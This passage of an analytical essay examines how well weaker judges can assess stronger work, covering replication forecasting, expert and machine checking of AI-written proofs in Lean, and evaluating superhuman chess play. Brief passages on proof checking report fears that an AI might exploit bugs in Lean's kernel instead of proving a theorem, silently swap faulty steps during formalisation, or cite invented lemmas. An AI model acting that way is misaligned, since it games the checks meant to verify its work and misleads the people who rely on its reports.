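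Laypeople could do this partly because the studies were about people. Anyone can form a view on whether comparing yourself with a popular person makes you unhappy, especially after a psychologist has rewritten the study in plain language. They would have little basis for judging a claim about a protein in a mouse tumour. Experts may not judge such claims well either. Marcoci and colleagues cite a survey in which cancer researchers, who had written an average of about 90 papers each, forecast the results of repeating five mouse experiments. They correctly predicted whether the replication would find a significant effect only 30% of the time, because most of them expected the experiments to replicate and none did.

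Marcoci and colleagues also asked 98 more experienced people, many of them graduate students or researchers, and 88 beginners, nearly all undergraduates, to predict whether claims from preprints about the pandemic would replicate. The experienced participants scored almost twice as high on a quiz about statistics and research methods. But after discussing the claims in groups, they classified 61% correctly, compared with 69% for the beginners. Always predicting success would have scored 66%, since 19 of the 29 claims replicated. Neither quiz scores nor experience with research on research reliably predicted accuracy.

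Neither beginners nor experts had much success, and the test was too small to reveal a modest difference between them, so it doesn't show that beginners can judge research as well as experts. The two groups probably did about equally well because the papers contained little of the information needed to forecast a replication, which left extra skill of little use.

### AI forecasters

SCORE also commissioned three AI systems to assess claims. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* reports that they matched the distribution of human judgements modestly well but failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't. The systems' developers had designed them to predict experts' judgements, which has the same drawback as training AI reviewers to match human scores.

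*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) had language models play the participants in 14 studies and checked whether the original effect appeared. The best model scored 77% on F1, which combines the share of positive cases a model identifies with the share of its positive predictions that are right. But nine of the 14 studies had replicated. If the score treats replication as the positive outcome, as is usual, a program that always predicted success would have scored 78%.

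The best recent evidence comes from a public competition that the Center for Open Science launched in 2025. Teams submitted programs that estimated the probability that each claim would replicate. The organisers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the claim replicated, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and a program that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

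In the first round, none of the ten teams beat a score of 0.25 on 132 claims. In the second, the best program from each of the fifteen teams beat that score, after training on the first round's results. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%, though always predicting success would have been about 55% accurate in the second round.

The third round, in 2026, used 41 claims about health behaviour, and only eight of fifteen teams beat 0.25. Even so, 61% of the claims the programs rated in the top fifth replicated, compared with 29% in the bottom fifth, according to the Center for Open Science. The programs' ratings were too high, perhaps because the programs were trained on earlier claims, which replicated more often.

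The Center for Open Science wants automated forecasts to score consistently below 0.20 before anyone relies on them to evaluate research. A forecaster who is equally confident about every claim, and whose confidence matches their accuracy, would score 0.20 by being right about 72% of the time. Human prediction markets already come close to that. Programs may soon match them, but it isn't clear how much more accurate any reader can be with the paper alone.

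### Do researchers stop relying on findings that fail?

In 2021, the economists Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy compared citations of papers retested in three replication projects. Papers that failed to replicate received more citations than those that replicated, and the gap did not shrink after the failures became public. Only 12% of later citations of the failed papers mentioned the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggested that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting.

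The study is weaker evidence for that explanation than for the citation pattern. It contains no rejected papers, so we can't tell from it what standards the reviewers applied. Citation counts are also very uneven, so a few famous papers can change the average of a small sample. A field can't learn much from a replication that most later authors don't mention, though some researchers may reasonably have thought that one failed replication did not settle the matter.

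### How much reading can replace repetition

Readers quickly learn most of what they can from a paper. Gordon and colleagues found that the prediction markets made 65% of their eventual improvement in accuracy within the first hour of trading, and 90% within a week. After that, the error fluctuated without consistently falling. More time would probably not have helped the traders find the 25 failures among the findings they trusted.

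Repeating studies separated true findings from false ones far better than any forecast made from reading them. Dreber and colleagues estimated that a typical finding in their sample had a 56% chance of being true after publication. A successful replication raised the typical chance to 98%, and a failed one lowered it to about 6%. These estimates depend on the market prices being accurate.

Reading is therefore most useful for deciding what to repeat. A result that informed readers doubt will probably fail to replicate, so others can avoid building on it until someone has tested it again. Results they trust still need checking, because about a third of the findings the markets trusted did not hold up. Psychologists waited seven years to learn which of the 2008 findings would replicate, and the SCORE results appeared 7 to 17 years after the original papers. Such delays are tolerable only in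 fields where people can still correct the mistake of trusting a false result once the replication is done.

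## How reliably do mathematicians check proofs they could not have found?

A mathematical proof should contain everything a reader needs to judge it, so nobody has to repeat it with new data. Someone who could never have found the proof can still check that each step follows from earlier ones. If judging is easier than doing in any field, it should be in mathematics. The record of mistakes in mathematics is also fairly clear, because once someone points out a gap in a proof, others can usually confirm it.

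### Errors in famous proofs

In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Kempe set that country aside, coloured the rest of the map, and then freed a colour for the last country by swapping two colours along a chain of countries. If the last country has five neighbours, the proof may need two such swaps at once. Either swap works by itself, but making one can spoil the other. Mathematicians accepted the proof until 1890, when Percy Heawood published a map on which the method fails.

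Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was short and used no advanced theory, so a lack of skill can't explain why readers missed its error for eleven years. They may have had little reason to suspect one, because the theorem is true and nobody could find a map that needed five colours. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved, using a computer, that no such map exists. Peter Guthrie Tait published a different proof in 1880, and its error also went unnoticed for eleven years.

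Referees did much better with Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Wiles announced the proof in June 1993 after seven years of work, and the journal divided the long manuscript among six referees. One of them, Nick Katz, went through his part line by line over the summer and asked Wiles about anything unclear. One question exposed a serious gap in an argument meant to limit the size of a certain group. Wiles needed another year and Richard Taylor's help to repair it.

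Nick Katz, a referee for Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, found a flaw in work he had not been able to produce himself. But he had already helped Wiles check the same technique before the announcement, and both had concluded that it worked. To find such a flaw, even a leading expert may need to read every line and have an author who answers questions honestly.

In 1998, Thomas Hales produced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof combined about 300 pages of text with a huge amount of computer calculation. After years of work, the twelve referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all the calculations, and the journal published it despite this.

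Hales then led a project to have a computer check every step. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that this took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of proof scripts. The project confirmed the theorem in 2014. The referees were right, but one success can't show whether proofs that referees consider 99% certain are correct 99% of the time.

Experts may also disagree about whether a proof is correct. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted about 500 pages that he said proved the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of three numbers when two of them add up to the third. The papers introduced so much new theory that few mathematicians could follow them. In 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and concluded that one crucial step had a gap. Mochizuki replied that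 they had misunderstood the theory. A journal based at Mochizuki's institute published the papers in 2021, but this did not settle the dispute, and anyone who can't follow the theory can only choose which expert to believe.

Like the detected forgeries, these cases can't show what share of errors checkers catch. Famous theorems also attract far more scrutiny than ordinary ones. Most published proofs have only one or two referees, and the STOC conference's experience with Google's reviewing tool suggests that even theorists often overlook problems in their own papers.

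### Thirty experts grade AI proofs

The First Proof project tests how well AI systems prove new theorems, and its records also show what happens when experts check the proofs. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gave four AI systems the same ten problems. Mathematicians had solved each problem in at most eight pages but had not published the solution. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and academic teams had built the other three by writing software that calls commercial models many times. One system failed to answer one problem for technical reasons, which left 39 solutions.

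Thirty experts refereed the solutions in June 2026, with two or three assigned to each solution and none told which system had written it. Correctness counted most. If referees were unsure how serious an error was, they asked whether a mathematician in the field could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction. If so, the solution needed only minor revisions. An editorial board then combined the reports into a single grade.

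| Grade | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any complaints are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | Errors are easy to correct, or the mathematics is right but the writing or citations are poor | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw needs significant work | 3 |
| Reject | The approach is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

The top two grades counted as a pass. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution, and the best system solved six.

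The referees mostly agreed. The editors' summaries mention no solution that one referee would have passed and another failed. For one solution, a referee wanted minor revisions while another thought the proof was essentially flawless. The hardest decision was about a proof that relied on a supposedly known fact. It cited two papers for this, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true, spent a long time working out how one might prove it, and debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. The editors rejected the solution.

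The two NeurIPS committees of 2021, by contrast, made different decisions on 23% of papers. Experts probably agree more easily on whether an argument is correct than on whether a paper is good enough. But First Proof's referees met in person and could ask each other to clarify the mathematics, so their judgements were not fully independent. In their reports, they also compared AI solutions with the human ones, so at least some referees knew the right answer. Referees of new research have no answer to compare with, and having one makes some errors easy to spot. Two of the rejected solutions, for instance, tried to prove the opposite of the truth.

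Abouzaid and colleagues report that the AI solutions tended to treat routine steps in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest ones. One solution covered easy material at length but gave the crucial step only a vague paragraph about "standard arguments". Two others relied on lemmas, or intermediate results, that did not appear in the sources they cited. Even a slightly weaker version of one of these would have settled an open conjecture.

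This pattern is dangerous for a less skilled judge. An expert knows which step is hard and checks it first. A weaker judge can confirm the routine steps, and may then reasonably start to trust the author just before reaching the step that fails. Judging 49 of 50 steps correctly is not enough, because a single false step invalidates a proof.

A small error can invalidate a proof, as one rejected AI solution shows. The AI had to decide whether a certain random process can settle into more than one long-term pattern. It cited a known result as if it held everywhere, but the result holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions on a set of probability zero. Ruling out those exceptions was the main difficulty. The AI presented its solution as a complete proof, and Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate the error.

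Other errors were ones a human author would be unlikely to make. One solution cited an earlier paper for a theorem essentially identical to the one it had to prove, then trivially deduced the answer. That paper, written by the mathematician who had set the problem, contains no such theorem. Another solution used an invented definition and cited a paper written before the concept existed in the form the problem needed. A judge who looks up the references can catch such mistakes without being able to follow the whole proof.

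Missing references were also common, even in correct proofs. The organiser, Lauren Williams, was surprised by an "egregious" lack of citations (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). Several solutions to one problem copied phrases and notation from an earlier paper without mentioning it. This is unfair to the paper's author and slows checking, because the referee has to work out where an idea comes from and whether somebody has already proved it.

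Checking these proofs took much more human effort than producing them. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered all ten problems for $117, but grading the four systems' work took thirty specialists. One referee judged a proof correct but found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line", because nothing explained the purpose of its technical arguments. Another thought an expert would need two days to a week to fix a solution that had the right approach.

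In October 2026, thirty experts graded five systems' answers to the ten new problems in First Proof's third batch, scoring correctness, exposition and the crediting of earlier work separately (*Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). Incorrect answers now lost points, to encourage systems to leave blank the problems they could not solve. First Proof reported that the best system solved nine problems and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used alone, solved seven for $36. Between them, the five systems solved all ten. Citations had improved, but referees considered them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. A third of the best system's answers received negative average scores for exposition. Within four months, AI proofs had become cheaper to produce and more often correct, but many were still unpleasant to read.

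### How a proof checker replaces the referee

A proof checker lets people trust a proof that nobody has read. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the one mathematicians use most. An author writes definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean's formal language, with as much help from AI as they like. Lean translates each proof into a form that spells out every step. A small program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if every step obeys the rules of logic.

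A proof assistant's kernel, the small program that checks each step of a formal proof, takes no account of who wrote the proof or how they found it. A confident tone doesn't affect the result, and a phrase like "by standard arguments" can't replace a missing step. To pass off a false theorem, someone would have to exploit a flaw in the kernel, slip in an unproved assumption, or make people misread what the theorem states. The judge therefore has to trust the kernel and read the statement carefully, but no longer has to trust the author. This is close to judging only the output, and the skill gap between author and checker hardly matters.

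Until recently, formal proofs took too much work to be widely used, but AI has changed that. Hales notes that Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

AI has also made the kernel's flaws more worrying. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026. Some people feared that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen any agent try this unless told to.

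The usual protection against a faulty proof checker is to run several written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a bug. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) announced that Lean would include four extra checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming that set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both con-leche and this proof under Breitner's supervision, and the official Lean kernel checked the proof. A bug in the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause an error, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language as a further check.

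### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that every zero has real part 1/2, except those at negative even numbers. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

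The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified the proof the next day. Mathlib is the main library of mathematics in Lean. Their statement gives four reasons for confidence:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
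- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers accepted it, including the official kernel and others written in different programming languages.

Lean code can run commands on the computer that compiles it, so in principle a proof's source files could interfere with the checking. The communities avoided this by checking an exported copy that contains only the proof.

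Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows that some of the checks were quick. The checker con-leche went through the full export in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer, and another checker, nanoda, took just under 28 minutes. The versions of con-leche and its translation that came with Lean could not process the file because they did not support one type of definition in it. They gave no verdict, rather than finding an error, and a newer version of con-leche accepted the proof.

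Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate set of checks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that Lean's official kernel accepted every one. Rubinstein also searched the files for unproved assumptions, because Lean lets authors add axioms and a careless or dishonest author could assume the hypothesis. He found that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

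Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code, an Anthropic product, to run their checks, so an AI from the family that helped write the proof also helped test it. This would be a weakness if nobody else had checked the proof, but many others repeated the work, and both mathematicians published what anyone needs to do the same.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof that is about 76,000 lines long, more than 200 times shorter than the original. By the next day, Rubinstein had confirmed that it proves the same statements and that six kernels accept it.

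On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, released Alessandro Masullo's draft of a proposed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, produced without AI. Brian Conrad had been examining it for months and had given extensive feedback. Vakil could say only that it looked good so far, and he hoped others would check it, formalise it and fill any small gaps.

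Mathematicians can be sure that the hypothesis is true because machines have confirmed Alpöge's proof, but they do not yet understand why it is true. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models, but the draft of 22 November reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions that it does not prove, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for those steps.

### What people still have to read

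Proof-checking software such as Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement means what they intended. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

A mistake that makes a formal statement false does no lasting harm, because nobody can prove the statement. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. If a definition accidentally described objects that don't exist, for example, almost any claim about them would be trivially true, and the proof checker's kernel would accept the proof. An AI that searches for any version of a statement it can prove may be especially likely to find such mistakes.

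The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case in this respect. Its formal statement takes one line on top of Mathlib's definitions. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described that statement well before Alpöge released the proof, so nobody could have shaped it to suit the proof.

Other statements are much harder to check. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite groups. To confirm that the formal statement is the right one, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. The author thought the best evidence that the statement is right was that Axiom's system had proved it, since a random mistake would probably have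 made the statement false. This argument is reassuring about honest mistakes, but less so about what an AI might do under pressure to succeed.

A paper may also come with Lean code that proves something other than the paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with such code, the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw the word "Lean" might have assumed so.

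*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired another 14. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, which fits the idea that formal checking prevents errors. But this is weak evidence, because more than half of all the papers had no Lean code.

Even when the formal theorem is the right one, the written proof may be wrong. An AI that translates a proof into Lean can replace a faulty step with a working one without reporting the change. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written argument. The theorem still has a valid proof, but the Lean check provides little evidence about the text people would read to learn why the theorem is true.

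Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical writing is harder than deciding whether a program halts, so no computer method can always do it. Experts can still agree on what a particular statement means, as they did with the Riemann hypothesis.

These problems will matter more as mathematicians build new work on AI-written definitions. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large formalisation effort but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

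### Why most research has no such checker

Lean can check a proof because mathematicians agree on the rules of logic and can state the theorem exactly. Whether a drug prevents heart attacks depends on what happens to patients. Lean could verify the statistics in a paper about the drug, but it could not show that the patients existed or that the result would replicate. Similarly, a physicist can prove what follows from a theory, but needs experiments to find out whether the theory describes the world.

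Many important questions are also too vague to formalise. Lean can't check whether a theorem is interesting, whether its author has credited earlier work, or whether an explanation helps anyone understand it. First Proof's referees had to judge novelty, exposition and attribution themselves.

A proof checker could verify some of the mathematics in AI safety research. For example, an AI could prove that a program never sends data to an outside computer, given a precise model of the program and the machine it runs on. But researchers have no agreed formal definition of honesty or of acting as people intend. If an AI proposed a definition and proved that another system satisfied it, people would still have to judge the definition, with no long-established one like those in Mathlib to compare it with.

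## Can weaker chess players tell how good stronger play is?

In chess, as in most research, nobody can prove which choice is best in a typical position. But every chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so even outsiders can see who won. Computer programs called engines now play far better than any human, so even a world champion who judges an engine's moves is judging stronger play than their own.

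A weaker player may want to know which of two players is stronger, whether a particular move is good, or why it is good. Each question is harder than the one before it.

### How many games show who is stronger?

Chess players have Elo ratings, which come from the results of their games and predict future results. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. If a player's rating is *D* points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

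1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

A rating lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (Regan, 2024) reports that an adult beginner has a rating of about 600, a master has 2200 to 2400, and only Magnus Carlsen was above 2800. The engine Stockfish 16 was rated 3544. By the formula, a human rated 2800 would score about 1.4% of the points against it. This estimate is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines.

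Anyone who can read a results table can see who is winning, without understanding a single move. But it takes more games than one might expect. Suppose a player with a 100-point lead plays *n* games and none are drawn. The player's share of wins will vary around 0.64 with a standard deviation of √(0.64 × 0.36 / *n*). For the stronger player to win more than half the games 95% of the time, 0.64 has to be 1.645 standard deviations above one half, so

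*n* ≈ 1.645² × 0.64 × 0.36 / 0.14² ≈ 32.

So it takes about thirty decisive games for the stronger player to come out ahead reliably. An observer would need about 100 games for an 80% chance of also ruling out, at the usual 5% threshold, that the players are equal. Larger gaps show up in far fewer games. With a 400-point rating lead, the stronger player wins a best-of-three match about 98% of the time.

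### What counts as a good move?

To judge a single move, we need to know what the alternatives would have led to. Computers have settled this for every position with at most six pieces, by working backwards from finished games and recording in tables how each position ends if both sides play perfectly. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2017) used these tables to check 24.6 million moves by amateurs and 880,000 by top players. It counted a move as an error only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

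In one study, the difficulty of the position predicted errors much better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock. A single good or bad move is therefore weak evidence of a player's strength, since weak players find easy moves and strong players miss hard ones.

For positions with more pieces, engines are usually the best guide available, but they can't identify the best move with certainty. Anderson and colleagues point out that an engine may rate one move above another when both lead to the same result.

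### Ranking world champions with a weaker engine

We can't tell from results which of two champions from different eras was stronger. Guid and Bratko (2006) tried to settle this in *Computers choose* by judging the moves. They used the chess engine Crafty to examine more than 37,000 positions from world championship matches between 1886 and 2006. For each position, they compared Crafty's evaluation of the champion's move with its evaluation of the move it considered best. Engines express an advantage in pawns, so a difference of 0.1 means the champion's move was a tenth of a pawn worse by Crafty's evaluation.

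José Raúl Capablanca, the third world champion, had the lowest average loss of the fourteen champions. His positions were also relatively simple. When Guid and Bratko estimated how the champions would have done in equally complex positions, Vladimir Kramnik came first.

Many readers objected that Crafty was rated only about 2620, lower than many of the champions it was used to judge. Riis (2006) argued in *Computer analysis of world champions* that the study had really measured how closely each champion played like Crafty. Crafty itself would get a perfect score by this method, and much stronger engines would score lower because they would more often choose different moves.

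Riis, a computer scientist who had played competitively, gave examples of brilliant moves that Crafty marked down. Bobby Fischer's rook capture against Bent Larsen was the only clear way to win, but Crafty rated it 0.41 pawns worse than another move. Garry Kasparov's bishop move against Nigel Short in 2001 may have been the only winning move, but Crafty marked it down by more than two pawns and left it out of its twenty best moves.

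Neither game was part of a title match, so these two moves did not affect the study. But similar mistakes could matter when champions' scores are close. In their 2006 match, Kramnik lost an average of 0.122 pawns per move and Veselin Topalov 0.133, according to Guid and Bratko. One undeserved two-pawn penalty every 185 moves would eliminate a gap of that size.

### When do a weak judge's errors average out?

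In a reply published with Riis's article, Guid and Bratko argued that a judge doesn't have to be stronger than the players to rank them correctly. Suppose a player finds the best move with probability *p*, the engine finds it with probability *c*, and each position has *n* inferior moves that are equally tempting. The engine credits the player when both choose the best move, or when both choose the same inferior one. If their mistakes are independent, the player's measured accuracy is

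*p*′ = *pc* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)/*n*.

Guid and Bratko considered three players who find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and an engine that finds it 70% of the time. If each position had ten inferior moves, the players would score 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9% when judged by the engine's choices. These scores are far too low, but they rank the players correctly. The third player also gets no advantage from being as accurate as the engine.

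In the formula, the measured accuracy rises with the true accuracy whenever *c* is greater than 1/(*n* + 1), the success rate of a random guess. So any judge who does better than guessing will rank the players correctly given enough moves, but a poor judge needs many more. The table shows how many moves by each player the judge needs to have a 95% chance of ranking the 90% player above the 80% player.

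| How often the judge finds the best move | Measured accuracy of the two players | Moves needed from each player |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% and 80% | about 70 |
| 70% | 63.3% and 56.6% | about 290 |
| 20% | 18.8% and 17.6% | about 5,600 |

All of this depends on the judge's mistakes being independent of the players'. Riis's examples suggest that they aren't, because Crafty failed on the kind of move that only a great player finds.

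An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose that Crafty picks the best move in nine positions out of ten, but in the tenth, a deceptive one, it picks a natural-looking but inferior move. A brilliant player finds the best move in 95% of the ordinary positions and 80% of the deceptive ones. A solid player finds it in 93% of the ordinary positions and only 10% of the deceptive ones. When either player misses the best move in a deceptive position, they play the natural one. Overall, the brilliant player finds the best move 93.5% of the time and the solid player 84.7%. But measured against Crafty's choices, the brilliant player would score 87.5% and the solid player 92.7%. Examining more games would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

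Guid and Bratko later repeated the analysis with stronger engines, and with Crafty looking fewer moves ahead. *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* reports that the clearest differences between players remained. Capablanca ranked above Max Euwe, and Euwe above Wilhelm Steinitz, with all four engines they tried. The order was the same even when Crafty looked only two plies ahead (one move by each player).

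Closer comparisons were less stable. Crafty always ranked Anatoly Karpov ahead of Kasparov, while the much stronger engine Rybka 3 ranked Kasparov ahead. Fischer also did significantly better when Rybka 3 was used. Riis had used moves by Kasparov and Fischer as his examples, so Crafty may well have underrated them for the reason he gave. But the effect was too small to overturn the big differences, so the invented example exaggerates what happened.

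A better engine can't remove every objection. Riis pointed out that in a drawn position, all moves that keep the draw are equally good against a perfect opponent. Against a human, the best of them may be the one that sets the hardest problems. Capablanca's low average shows that he made few moves that engines rated poorly, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes he provoked.

### Estimating a rating from the moves

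A better test of this approach is to judge players whose strength is already known from their results. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, did this with more than 6,000 games between similarly rated players, from 1600 to 2700. They judged the play with Rybka 3, at a setting whose strength was probably 2650 to 2700, about the level of the best players in the sample.

Guid and Bratko had looked mainly at the move played and the move the engine rated best. Regan and Haworth used the evaluations of all the reasonable moves, because the alternatives affect how much a choice reveals about the player. Nearly everybody plays a move that is obviously best, but when five moves are about equally good, a player might choose any of them.

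Their model describes a player by two numbers. The sensitivity, *s*, reflects how well the player notices small differences between moves, and a lower value is better. The consistency, *c*, reflects how reliably the player avoids bad moves. If a move is *δ* pawns worse than the best one, the model first calculates

*y* = e^(−(*δ*/*s*)^*c*).

If the player chooses the best move with probability *p*₀, the probability of choosing the inferior move is *p*₀^(1/*y*). The probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1, which determines *p*₀. Regan and Haworth then searched for the values of *s* and *c* that best matched how players at each rating had played.

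For example, in a position with only two reasonable moves, one of them 0.16 pawns worse, and with *c* set to 0.5, a player with *s* = 0.16 chooses the better move 67% of the time, and a player with *s* = 0.08 chooses it 73% of the time. (Both values of *s* are within the range that Regan and Haworth found.) We could learn almost nothing from one such choice about which player made it. Each player would have to make about 300 choices for the better player to have a 95% chance of showing the higher accuracy.

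The fitted values changed smoothly with the players' ratings. In *Human Decision Making (At Chess)*, Regan describes a strong linear correlation between ratings estimated from moves and official Elo ratings. A top player's games in one year provide 1,500 to 3,000 usable moves, over which the errors can average out.

This is good evidence that a judge no stronger than the best players can measure skill from a player's moves. But the method was calibrated on players whose results were known. If a new kind of player won with moves that the engine undervalued, the method would underestimate the player's rating, and only the results would reveal the error.

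### How experts react to a machine's moves

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, one of whom thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and Go players now regard the move as a famous example of a strong idea that people had overlooked. The win alone doesn't prove that the move was strong, since a player can win despite a bad move.

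Kasparov seems to have made the opposite mistake when he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. In the first game, the machine made a strange rook move that Kasparov reportedly took as a sign of very deep calculation. One of its designers later said a bug had caused the move. In the second game, Kasparov resigned in a position that analysts soon thought he could have drawn.

People remember these stories because the reactions were striking, so we can't use them to estimate how often experts misjudge a stronger player's moves. They do show that an expert can mistake a good move for an error, or an error for a brilliant move.

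In *Turing Tests in Chess*, Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024) tested a related skill, whether amateurs could tell a human opponent from an engine. The 24 participants, whose average online rating was 1564, each played eight fast games without knowing which they faced. The opponent always moved after ten seconds, so participants could not use its speed as a clue. They correctly called full-strength Stockfish an engine in 36 of 48 games (75%), and wrongly called a human amateur an engine in 14 of 48 (29%).

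In a quarter of the games, players failed to recognise Stockfish as an engine, even though it is far stronger than any human and they lost nearly every game against it. Some who thought it was human mentioned moves that seemed less than optimal. Stronger participants tended to rate Stockfish as stronger, but with only 24 people this could easily be chance.

Participants were much worse at detecting Maia, an engine trained to imitate human amateurs. They mistook it for a human in 33 of 48 games, almost as often as they recognised the real human (34 of 48). Engines may be easier to detect when they play as well as they can than when they are trained to play like humans.

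### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Recognising that a move is strong is different from understanding why. The best test of whether people can learn to understand superhuman play used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in its play that were new to people and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, who had all held world championship titles.

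AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of internal numbers. Schut and colleagues compared these numbers along the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with those along sequences it rejected. They searched for a simple pattern *v*, using as few of the numbers as possible, that was at least as strong at every step of the preferred sequence:

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻,

where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the internal numbers for the preferred and rejected sequences. They called such a pattern a concept.

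Many of these concepts were already familiar to people, or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore kept a concept only if examples of it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero find the right move in new positions. This requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because those concepts did not fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

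Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, without any name or explanation for the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's answers | Solved afterwards |
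|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but together they still missed more than half of the new puzzles. The puzzles were unusually hard because Schut and colleagues had looked for concepts in positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed. The grandmasters would match AlphaZero more often in ordinary positions.

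The evidence that the grandmasters learned the concepts is encouraging but weak. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. If the lessons had no effect, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the gains and losses they list imply a standard error of at least 0.3.

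The study also had no comparison group that tried both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers. The grandmasters may simply have realised that the puzzles had strange solutions and started looking for them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with top players, who routinely look for unusual ideas.

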